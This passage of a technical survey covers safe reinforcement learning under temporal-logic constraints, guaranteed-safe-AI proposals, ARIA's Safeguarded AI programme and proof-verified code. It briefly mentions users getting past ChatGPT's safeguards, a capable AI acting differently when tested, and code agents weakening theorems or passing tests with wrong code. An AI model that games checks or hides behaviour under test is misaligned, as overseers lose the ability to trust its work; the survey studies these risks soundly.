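- Threshold: choose the cheapest policy among those whose satisfaction probability is at least a stated figure.
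- Penalty: choose the policy with the lowest value of cost + w × (violation probability), where w is a weight.

These definitions can select different policies. Suppose policy X satisfies the formula with probability 0.99 at a cost of 100, and policy Y satisfies it with probability 0.98 at a cost of 1. The maximal-probability rule selects X, which adds 99 to the cost to raise the probability of satisfaction by one percentage point. A threshold of 0.95 selects Y. Under the penalty rule, X scores 100 + 0.01w and Y scores 1 + 0.02w, so the rule selects X only if w exceeds 9,900.

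The maximal-probability rule needs no extra number from the designer, but it would select X even if X's advantage were one in a million. A learner that estimates probabilities from samples can't reliably detect such a small difference, so in practice this rule needs a tolerance. A threshold can be impossible to meet, as 0.995 is here. It can also favour choosing at random. With a threshold of 0.985, a robot that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between X and Y just meets the threshold, at an expected cost of 50.5. The penalty rule always gives an answer, but the designer has to decide how large the penalty for a violation should be.

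### Why a limit on expected cost is different

Safe RL more often uses a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cumulative cost below a limit. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this framework and combines several costs into one weighted, discounted sum. PPO is proximal policy optimisation, a deep RL algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

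A limit on expected cost does not determine the satisfaction probability. Suppose each entry into c has a cost of 1 and the limit on the expected total is 1. A robot that enters c once in every run meets the limit, but its satisfaction probability is 0. A robot that enters c 100 times in one run out of 100, and never in the others, also meets the limit, but its satisfaction probability is 0.99. Discounting also weakens the limit, because with a discount factor of 0.99, an entry at step 1,000 adds only about 0.00004 to the total.

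For safety properties, a designer can remove the difference between the constrained MDP and the threshold rule by assigning an undiscounted cost of 1 to the first entry into an unsafe state and no cost to later entries. The expected cost then equals the probability of violation. This doesn't work directly for G F b, because a robot that stops visiting b violates the formula but not at any particular step.

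Voloshin and colleagues contrast the "expected" violations of constrained MDPs with "absolute" ones under a formula. Violation is absolute for a single run, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't, but a policy still has only a probability of satisfying it. If p is 0.5 in the packet example, the best policy violates the formula half the time.

### Planning with a sampler

Voloshin and colleagues adopt the maximal-probability rule and split the cost into two parts. J is the expected total cost before a run settles into the set of states it never leaves, and g is the average cost per step after that. Both count only runs that satisfy the formula. They minimise J + λg among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, where λ sets the weight of the long-run cost. For the patrol robot, J could be the energy it uses to reach its circuit and g the energy per step while patrolling.

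Their algorithm, LTL Constrained Planning (LCP), rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the labels are known.
- The program has a generative model, which here means a sampler that returns a random next state for any state and action.
- The designer knows a number β > 0 that is no larger than the minimum transition probability.
- Every step costs at least c_min, which is above zero, and at most c_max.

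A generative model is more powerful than a simulator that can only reset to a starting state and step forward. It would let engineers place the simulated patrol robot at the wet shortcut as often as they liked. The assumption about costs prevents a policy from circling forever at zero cost, and Voloshin and colleagues say that adding a tiny cost to each step can replace this assumption.

LCP works on the product of the environment and an LDBA, in four steps:

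1. Sample every action in every product state often enough to see all possible transitions.
2. Find the regions in which the agent can satisfy the formula forever.
3. In each region, find a policy with a low average cost that keeps returning to an accepting state.
4. Find the policy that reaches these regions with the highest probability and, among such policies, at the lowest cost.

#### Finding the regions

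The number of samples in step 1 grows roughly as 1/β. The exact bound is (5/β) · log(100 · |S|² · |A| / (β²δ)), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the permitted probability of error. For the patrol, with 300 product states, five actions, β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 14,900 samples of each action in each state, which is more than necessary. With 1,500 samples, the chance of missing a particular transition of probability 0.01 is about 3 in 10 million. There are at most 150,000 such transitions, so the chance of missing any of them is below 5 per cent.

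After that, the program treats every transition it has not seen as impossible. It then computes the maximal end components, which are those not contained in a larger one, and keeps the ones with an accepting state. In the patrol example, the actions permitted in such a component exclude the wet shortcut, because the robot could slide into c and never return to the component.

#### Acting cheaply inside a region

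In step 3, the program assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow, whereas a robust shield assumes the worst. The lowest-cost behaviour the program finds may never visit an accepting state. In one of Voloshin and colleagues' examples, moving back and forth between two ordinary states has a cost of 4 per step but violates the formula, while choosing at random among all the permitted actions has a cost of 5. An agent that almost always moves back and forth but occasionally takes a random permitted action satisfies the formula with probability 1 at an average cost close to 4.

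This solution can favour long waits. Suppose the patrol robot uses 1 unit of energy when it waits and 5 when it moves. A 24-move round without waiting uses 5 units per step. If the robot also waits for 1,000 steps in each round, the average falls to about 1.1, and a longer wait lowers it further. No patrol therefore achieves the lowest possible average, and a policy that comes close to it hardly patrols at all. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot, which must walk between an office and a coffee room forever, may take exponentially long to complete one loop. They suggest adding deadlines to the formula, or changing the cost function to favour frequent visits to accepting states. Changing the cost function is safe here because it can't alter which policies satisfy the formula.

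#### Reducing the rest to reachability

The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching one of these regions, so step 4 becomes a stochastic shortest path problem, in which an agent has to reach a target at the lowest expected cost. Entering region i adds λg_i to account for the long-run cost.

Some runs get stuck where they can't reach any region, and their cost would grow without limit. The program caps it at V̄/ε_φ, where V̄ is an upper bound on the cost of reaching a region and ε_φ is the loss of satisfaction probability that the designer will tolerate. The cap works as a penalty on violations, so with a tolerance, the maximal-probability rule becomes a penalty rule whose weight the program sets automatically. For policies X and Y, with V̄ = 100, a tolerance of 0.005 gives a penalty of 20,000, which is above 9,900, so the program selects X.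 A tolerance of 0.02 gives a penalty of 5,000, and the program selects Y, whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of the maximum.

### What the sample-complexity theorem promises

Under these assumptions, Voloshin and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, LCP's policy has a satisfaction probability within ε_φ of the maximum and a cost within ε_V of the optimum, after a number of samples of each action in each state of order

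1/β + (1/ε_V²) · [ |S|² V̄⁴ / (c_min² ε_φ⁴) + λ² Σ |A_i|² c_max² / (1 − Δ_i)² ]

apart from logarithmic factors. Here cost means J + λg multiplied by the satisfaction probability. The 1/β term pays for finding the possible transitions, the term with V̄ for planning the way to the regions, and the sum for estimating long-run costs, with one entry for each region. |A_i| is the number of states in region i, and Δ_i is a coefficient between 0 and 1 that is high when the agent's position depends for a long time on where it started.

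The bound is polynomial, but it can be enormous. For the patrol, with V̄ = 100, c_min = 1, ε_V = 1 and ε_φ = 0.01, the term containing V̄ is by itself about 10²¹ samples of each action in each state. Voloshin and colleagues consider the bound loose, and outline improvements that would reduce it to about 10¹² in this example if the environment is not too chaotic. The sum is infinite if Δ_i equals 1, unless λ is zero. Under the paper's definition, Δ_i equals 1 if two states in the region have no possible next state in common, such as two distant cells on a floor, so the theorem appears to give no finite bound on long-run cost for many navigation tasks.

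The claim that the policy's cost is within a small ε_V of the optimum also fails when the tolerance of 0.02 leads to Y, because Y's cost is about 98 lower than that of X, the best policy under the maximal-probability rule. The proof assumes that the two policies have equal satisfaction probabilities, but they are only close. This error does not harm the user, who has already accepted the lower probability and gets a lower cost than promised.

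For simplicity, the main analysis also ignores paths from one region to another. If the robot has to pass through a region where patrolling has a high average cost to reach one where it has a low average cost, the basic algorithm stops at the first region. A modified version tries every non-empty combination of regions as the target. This doesn't raise the order of magnitude of samples needed, but it takes more computation, since ten regions have 1,023 combinations. To guarantee the lowest long-run average cost, λ must also exceed a threshold that the designer may be unable to check.

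Theorists have since looked for tighter bounds. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) reports the first near-optimal sample-complexity guarantee with a generative model for tasks in which an agent must keep returning to certain states under constraints.

### How LCP performed

Voloshin and colleagues compared LCP with LCRL, the Q-learning method that rewards visits to accepting sets not yet visited, and with a version of LCRL with extra guidance in its cost function. In a Pacman game on a five-by-eight grid, the agent had to collect food and always avoid a ghost, which chased it with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise moved at random. LCP's satisfaction probability approached 1 much faster than that of either alternative. LCP found a good policy after about 11 samples of each action in each state, although the theory requires about 350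 just to find the regions. A run counted as satisfying the formula if the agent avoided the ghost for 100 steps.

In the mountain car task, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The researchers divided its positions and speeds into 1,024 cells. LCP again approached a satisfaction probability of 1. LCRL failed to learn without hints but did fairly well with them. In the packet example, with p = 0.5, LCP found the route with the best possible probability. LCRL came close, but did worse with the hints.

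A stricter formula also required the office robot to reach the office in one step and then alternate between the two rooms every five steps. LCP followed this schedule even with few samples, while LCRL rarely did, with or without hints.

These results support LCP as a way to satisfy formulas with little data, but they are weaker evidence about performance under a constraint. Every step in every experiment had a cost of 1, so the long-run average cost was 1 whatever the agent did. The experiments could reward a quicker route to a region, but they did not test whether LCP finds lower-cost behaviour inside one.

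### Carrying the aim to deep reinforcement learning

LCP has to list every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, replace the constraint with a single objective that a neural network can optimise:

maximise R + λV

R is the expected discounted reward for performance. V stands in for the probability of satisfying the formula. It counts visits to accepting states and discounts only at those visits, so slow rounds count as much as quick ones.

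Shah and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective has the highest possible V, and the highest R among such policies, if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)).

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step, and γ is their discount factor. Every policy that doesn't achieve the highest V must fall short of it by more than ε. An agent that gives up the highest V therefore loses more than λε, and it can gain at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in return. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, λ must exceed 10,000.

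The gap is a strong assumption. If one junction matters, a policy that takes the right turn with probability 0.999 has nearly the best V, and one with probability 0.9999 comes closer still, so no gap exists among all randomised policies. In some environments, no policy achieves the highest satisfaction probability. For example, a robot may have to move, but be less likely to slip the slower it goes. Optimising the objective then sacrifices R for ever smaller gains in V. Shah and colleagues point out that the gap is sufficient but not necessary, and that designers often can't check it, so they treat λ as a setting to tune.

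#### Cycle Experience Replay

Even a correct objective may give the agent little to learn from. In the FlatWorld test environment, an agent moves freely on a plane. It must repeatedly visit red, green and yellow regions and never enter blue ones, and it earns small bonuses in purple regions. It gets no reward for the formula until it has visited all three colours, so it tends to collect only the bonuses.

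Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER) rewards partial progress through the automaton:

1. Before training, list every path from the automaton's initial state to an accepting state, and every path from one accepting state to the next, leaving out detours that loop back on themselves.
2. After each episode, divide the run at its visits to accepting states.
3. For each stretch and each listed path, add 1/n for every transition of the path that the agent took, where n is the path's length. Count each transition only once per stretch.
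4. Reward the stretch according to the path with the highest total.

Suppose an agent in FlatWorld visits red and then green before the episode ends. One listed path requires all three colours at once and gives no reward. Another requires red, then yellow and green together, and gives 1/2. A third requires red, green and yellow in turn and gives 1/3 + 1/3. CyclER uses this last path because its total is the highest, so the agent receives 1/3 for each colour. The choice matters because some paths are impossible in the environment, for example when the yellow and green regions do not overlap. The patrol robot would receive 1/2 at a and 1/2 at b, and could not receive the first 1/2 again before reaching b.

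For harder environments, CyclER can also reward movement towards the next transition, using a measure such as the distance to a region. Shah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the best policy for the shaped objective still satisfies the formula with close to the highest possible probability.

They trained policies with PPO in FlatWorld and two simulated robot environments. In ZonesEnv, a robot had to keep visiting four coloured zones, with small penalties in hazard areas. In ButtonsEnv, it had to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and it could collect bonuses. They mainly compared against LCER, an earlier method that uses the unshaped V and learns more from each run by replaying it as if the automaton had been in other states. The table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state per run, then the average performance reward.

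| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 visits, 45.3 | 1.8 visits, −27.8 | 2.6 visits, 30.4 |
| LCER | 0 visits, 103.4 | 0 visits, −3.8 | 0 visits, 118.8 |
| LCER, trained on the formula alone | 0.8 visits, 30.8 | 0 visits, −2.7 | 0.6 visits, 13.2 |

Two other methods, which reward closeness to satisfying the formula, made no visits in either robot environment. LCER earned more performance reward than CyclER in every environment, but it did so by ignoring the formula.

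In FlatWorld, CyclER trained on the formula alone made 2.2 visits and earned a performance reward of 27.4, so including that reward in training raised it by about 65 per cent with little change in visits. Behaviour changed abruptly between λ = 200 and λ = 300. At weights of 100 and 200, the agent averaged no visits and earned 62.7 and 69.6. At 300 it made 2.0 visits and earned 37.2, and the results at 400 were similar. Policies X and Y show the same kind of switch when the penalty weight passes 9,900.

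These figures are not satisfaction probabilities, because two visits in a finite run are weak evidence that an agent will keep making visits forever, and an agent that enters a blue region after its second visit still counts as having made two. The table also reports the best policies found during training, averaged over 50 runs.

### Which guarantees survive a neural network

LCP's PAC guarantee doesn't hold in a continuous state space, because a program can't sample every action in every state. Dividing the space into cells makes the number of state-action pairs finite but changes the system. In the mountain car experiment, the sampler picked a random position and speed within the current cell before each move. The guarantee applies to that randomised model but doesn't extend to the original mountain car system.

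Shah and colleagues' theorems apply to continuous spaces because they describe which policy is best, not how to find it. However, they don't limit how far a trained network may fall short of that policy. The shortfall can be large. In FlatWorld, LCER optimised the same combined objective without the shaping, at the best λ the researchers could find, and its policy never completed the task.

### Constraints in models that predict whole runs

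Some agents learn only from a fixed set of recorded runs. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) adds formulas to two models of this type, the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer. Both represent a run as a sequence of tokens for states, actions and rewards, and both are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from those before it. The formulas are written in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs, in which "eventually at the goal" means reaching the goal before the run ends.

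Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

α · L_φ + (1 − α) · L_D

L_D measures how badly the model predicts the recorded runs. L_φ is −log P, where P is the estimated probability that a run generated by the model satisfies the formula. To compute P, the program samples runs from the model and passes them through an automaton. It replaces definite tokens and automaton states with probabilities so that it can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would affect P.

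Ansarifard and colleagues tested the method on a grid with bombs and goals. Without L_φ, the Decision Transformer hit a bomb in every run. Values of α up to 0.4 changed nothing. At 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it avoided every bomb and reached a goal in every run. Its average return rose from −1.46 to −0.78.

The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. For "never hit a bomb", its satisfaction rate rose from 35.3 to 49.9 per cent. When the formula also required a goal, the rate rose from 1.8 to 4.7 per cent. Ansarifard and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the Trajectory Transformer also predicts states, so it can lower L_φ by predicting safe states after a dangerous action, and only L_D discourages this.

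This is again a penalty method, and it offers no guarantee during training or use. But unlike a shield, it needs no model of the environment and accepts any LTLf formula. The results come from three training runs per setting on one small environment, so the perfect scores at α = 0.8 don't show how the method would behave on another grid.

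## The case for extending the method to general-purpose AI

Each method so far applies to a task that someone can describe completely, such as a floor with labelled cells or a grid with bombs and goals. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want the same kind of guarantee for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. They compare such systems with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose makers must demonstrate their safety, and argue that tests can't do this for AI. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

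### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

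"Safety" here covers any important requirement, not only the safety properties of temporal logic. The patrol robot's shield already has all three parts: an abstraction of the floor, a formula, and an algorithm that solves the game. A general-purpose system needs a world model because most requirements concern outcomes. Without a model, a verifier can check that the command is "north", but not that moving north keeps the robot out of c.

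Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table condenses their levels.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a black-box simulator | Learned causal models, which human experts fully audit at level 3 | Verified abstractions of physical laws (4); requirements that hold in every possible world, so that no model is necessary (5) |
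| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written formulas for limited properties (3); logic with learned concepts (4); AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties (6); everything humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or various kinds of test | Automated searches for failures, which at levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever | A known limit on what a finite search has missed (8); a sound bound on the probability of failure (9); the same with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

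They consider a verifier strong enough only if it is at level 8 or above. Kong and colleagues' certificates with bounds over whole cells would be at level 9, and the sampled version would be at about level 8. A thousand successful trial runs would be at level 1 or 2, however good the robot is.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI. The AI can be an uninterpretable neural network if the verifier must approve each output before anything acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe two ways to make the output correct by construction. In program synthesis, a solver turns the specification into logical constraints and derives a program that satisfies them. In automated planning, a planner searches the world model for actions that reach a goal and satisfy the specification, so the search also verifies the plan. Classical planners need a deterministic world described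 by true-or-false variables. Extensions to uncertain worlds offer bounds or asymptotic guarantees instead.

During use, a monitor compares observations with the world model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the two don't match. Operators can also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again afterwards, so each proof has to cover only a short time.

### When the world model is wrong

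A proof covers the model, not the world, as the cart with worn brakes showed. Somani (*Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough*, 2026) supports formal methods but calls it "a category error" to expect them to prove that a system will never do anything bad. They can only rule out particular behaviours within a defined boundary. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a broader objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, and give three replies.

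Their first reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets an n-step specification in the model then meets it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 98 per cent for 200 steps but 37 per cent for 10,000, so it is useful for a robot's shift but not for a patrol that never ends. Using it also requires knowing ε, and past data may be a poor guide because, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn, powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

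They also argue that an AI able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This is a good reason to think the world is predictable enough for such plans. For a guarantee, however, people must be able to trust and preferably audit the verifier's model, and the AI's predictions might exist only inside a network that nobody can interpret. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, while an attacker needs to predict only the effects that matter to one plan.

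Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then examine and dispute them, which is an advantage over test results. The assumptions may still be false, though, and a developer may have no model good enough to support the guarantee regulators want.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict what each person will do, but, as in reactive synthesis, allowing too many behaviours can make the specification impossible for a useful system to meet. If the model allows a pedestrian to step in front of a car at any moment, the only way to guarantee that the car never hits one may be to keep it parked. Excluding that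 behaviour from the model lets the car drive, but the proof then doesn't cover pedestrians who step out.

### Harms that are hard to define

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm may work until a system is optimised against it and finds harmful advice that scores as harmless.

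Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties and suggest several ways to reduce them. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation. Developers can also write requirements for a whole system when they can't write them for its parts. For example, nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car does not collide with anything" is easy to state in terms of positions. AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should optimise.

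Their most convincing reply concerns narrower products, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in permitted places. These need no general definition of harm, but they protect people only from particular dangers and don't make a general-purpose assistant safe. Even a narrow formula can differ from what its author meant.

### Proofs about large networks

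Chiatti and colleagues write that guarantees from neural network verification often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation, and count scalability among the field's core open problems. Ammann, the programme director of the largest project considered here, similarly concedes in her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable".

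Proponents respond that the work can be divided as in the certificate methods: an AI searches for a proof, and a small trusted program checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can understand even if they understand neither the system nor the proof. For neural controllers, Ammann relies on learned certificates, which are much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend dividing a system into components and proving a contract for each, or replacing a network with ordinary software that does the same job.

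This division of labour works best when the proof is a list of logical steps. Checking a neural certificate can also take a lot of computation, because the number of cells in a method like Kong and colleagues' grows steeply with each added dimension. A better AI could help by finding certificates with a simpler structure or a way to split the system, but faster search alone wouldn't reduce the number of cells.

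### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this agenda through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

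Nine teams received funding for applications. One of them, described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), plans to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries with multi-agent RL, where many learners share an environment. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, considers the lack of rigorous safeguards the fundamental obstacle to industrial use. His team set out to write safety specifications and test problems for the power grid.

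ARIA has since changed the programme's scope twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the second phase of its applications in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, one reason was that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

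The programme now builds open-source tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs while people check the assumptions. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack each system. Energy grids and supply chains remain among the longer-term aims, and existing projects in those areas will continue to their scheduled end.

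The programme page reports preparatory work but no finished control system with a guarantee. For example, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising applications. ARIA changed direction largely because AI was advancing so quickly, so the change doesn't refute the original idea. But it removes the planned second phase that would have tested the idea in physical industries.

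### Language models that must follow a grammar

Some language models already produce outputs with guarantees. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program tracks the text so far and finds the tokens that could still lead to valid text under a given grammar. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. Chiatti and colleagues compare this to a shield, and it works like the patrol robot's pre-shield, with a grammar in place of the safety automaton.

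Suppose a language model sends commands to the patrol robot, and the grammar allows only "go to" followed by a, b or c. If the program implements the grammar correctly, every completed command has this form by construction, so nobody needs to measure how often it does. An output that reaches a length limit may be unfinished. The guarantee covers only the form of the command, so "go to c" is valid whether or not the robot should go there.

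The constraint can even make the choice of content worse. Suppose the model starts with token A 90 per cent of the time and token B 10 per cent of the time. Only 1 per cent of its continuations from A are valid, but all of its continuations from B are. About 8 per cent of the unconstrained model's valid texts would then start with A. When the program applies the constraint one token at a time, 90 per cent of the texts start with A, because the program checks only whether a valid continuation exists, not how likely it is.

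### Code that comes with a proof

A stronger guarantee is possible when a model writes a program together with a proof. Many projects use Lean, a language for programs and mathematics in which a small trusted component, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. For a sorting program, the theorem might be that for every input list, the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds for all lists, including those that no tester would try.

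*Maestro* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents for such tasks. The agent that writes the code may edit only marked parts of the file and may not change the specification or the theorem. Otherwise it could make its task easier by weakening the theorem. For example, if it deleted the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Speed is a separate aim in the agent's instructions, because proving that a program's output is correct doesn't show that the program is fast.

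Dalrymple also sees this as an advantage for training, because a model that learns from tests may find incorrect code that passes them, whereas a proof checker's kernel accepts only a proof that covers all cases.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents produced about 5,100 theorems, with 125,000 lines of proof, for working cryptographic software written in Rust. The estimated average cost was a few dollars per line of Rust, though it varied widely with the algorithm and the model.

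In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a larger verification result for the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the DeepMind researchers Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri call it the first verification at this depth of a widely used protocol's implementation. The work took four weeks. People and models wrote the specifications together, human experts reviewed every one, and AI agents produced the proofs. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved the copy insecure in both cases.

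The proof covers the compiled program as well as its design. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for linking it to the processor's instructions. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the theorems cover confidentiality, authentication and recovery after certain compromises, for one library on one type of processor. They don't cover the rest of the app or the phone. They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust, and they assume that the low-level cryptographic components work.

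These projects are individual successes that experts chose and helped to complete, so they don't show how often an agent would succeed with a new program. Some success rates are available for mathematics. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a related system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5 per cent, and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 8.9 per cent. Because these problems were unsolved, the rates are of little use for predicting performance on routine software. The system usually found no proof, but a failed attempt doesn't produce a false theorem that the kernel accepts, so a low success rate doesn't make the accepted proofs less reliable.

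### Why code is easier to verify than a robot's behaviour

Someone checking a program has every instruction in the file and a processor manual that defines what each one does. A theorem about the program can cover all possible inputs, including an attacker's, so nobody has to estimate how likely each one is. In terms of Dalrymple and colleagues' levels, a theorem about a sorting program needs almost no world model. By contrast, the patrol robot's behaviour also depends on how often its wheels slip on a wet floor, which its builders have to measure.

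Failure during the search also does little harm. An agent can submit a thousand faulty proofs and lose only computing time, while a robot that learns by trial and error may have to slide into c. Programmers can often state exactly what a sorting or encryption program should do, but it is much harder to specify how a household robot or a source of medical advice should behave.

Proofs about software rely on assumptions about the hardware that runs it, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of that hardware. For most software, the gap between the assumptions and the hardware is small because manufacturers design processors to behave as their manuals describe. The gap can be larger for a physical environment such as a warehouse floor, which nobody designs to match the transition function in a formal model.

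A language model could write the patrol robot's controller in Lean and prove a theorem such as "if each crossing of the shortcut leads into c with probability at most 0.01, then the probability that at least one of five crossings does so is at most 0.05". The kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows from the condition, but the builders can find out only from data whether the floor meets that condition.

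## Does maximising reward maximise the chance of satisfying the formula?

An agent that learns from data usually maximises a discounted reward, and the policy that maximises it may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and earns a reward of 1 when it arrives. Route A always reaches the goal after 20 steps. Route B reaches it at once with probability 0.5, and otherwise leaves the robot stuck for ever. Route A satisfies the formula "eventually at the goal" with probability 1, and route B satisfies it with probability 0.5.

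With a discount factor γ of 0.95, route A is worth 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, and route B is worth 0.5, so a perfect learner picks B. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the learner pick A, which is then worth 0.82. But if A takes 200 steps instead of 20, it is worth only 0.13, and the learner picks B again. At γ = 0.99, A is worth more than B only if it takes at most 68 steps. A better optimiser would still pick B in these cases, because B is the best policy for this reward.

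### Why no discount factor works everywhere

The four-state example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, with its choice between an even gamble and waiting for a chance of ε per step, shows how high γ has to be. If the agent earns 1 for every step at the goal, their formulas imply that waiting earns more only if

ε > (1 − γ)/γ

This threshold is about 1 per cent for γ = 0.99 and 0.1 per cent for γ = 0.999. For any choice of γ, some values of ε fall below the threshold.

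Designing the reward more carefully cannot always solve the problem either. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who knows an environment's states, actions and labels but not its transition probabilities. The designer wants a reward and a discount factor that make every best policy for the reward also a best policy for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. They prove that this is impossible in general, even for the formula "eventually at the goal".

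Their proof uses an environment much like the one above. A direct action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. A waiting action leads to a state from which the agent reaches the goal with probability q at each step.

1. Suppose p = 1 and q = 0. The direct action always succeeds and the waiting action never does, so a correct reward must pay more for the direct action, by some margin.
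2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are too small to close this margin.
3. Now raise q slightly above 0, so that the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step t, and lower p slightly below 1. The expected returns hardly change, so the direct action still earns more.
4. The waiting action now reaches the goal with probability 1 and the direct action only with probability p, so the reward selects the wrong one.

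For example, with γ = 0.99, rewards after step 1,000 make up about 0.004 per cent of the largest possible return. If q is one in a million, the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the waiting state by then.

The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history of a run, and a similar one works for safety properties. It shows that every choice of reward and discount factor fails for some transition probabilities, but it doesn't rule out a choice that works for a particular environment. For example, a designer who knew that route A takes at most 200 steps could choose a suitable γ.

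The proof also assumes that the designer doesn't change the environment. It doesn't cover the schemes with a random ending or two discount factors, because they add an automaton and sometimes an extra final state. However, those schemes need a parameter above an unknown threshold.

A correct objective may not help if the learner finds only a near-optimal policy. Alur and colleagues call a translation robust if policies close enough to optimal for the reward are also near-optimal for the formula. They prove that no translation from safety properties to discounted rewards is robust in every environment if each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the original.

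### Discounting visits instead of steps

For recurring tasks, discounting can also favour frequent visits to accepting states over guaranteed ones, as when the patrol robot gambles on a shortcut. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) give an example in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. A steady action guarantees a visit every two steps. With probability α, a risky action leads to a visit at every step, and otherwise to none. The risky action has the higher expected discounted reward whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ). This threshold falls towards 0.5 as γ rises, so raising γ makes the error more likely.

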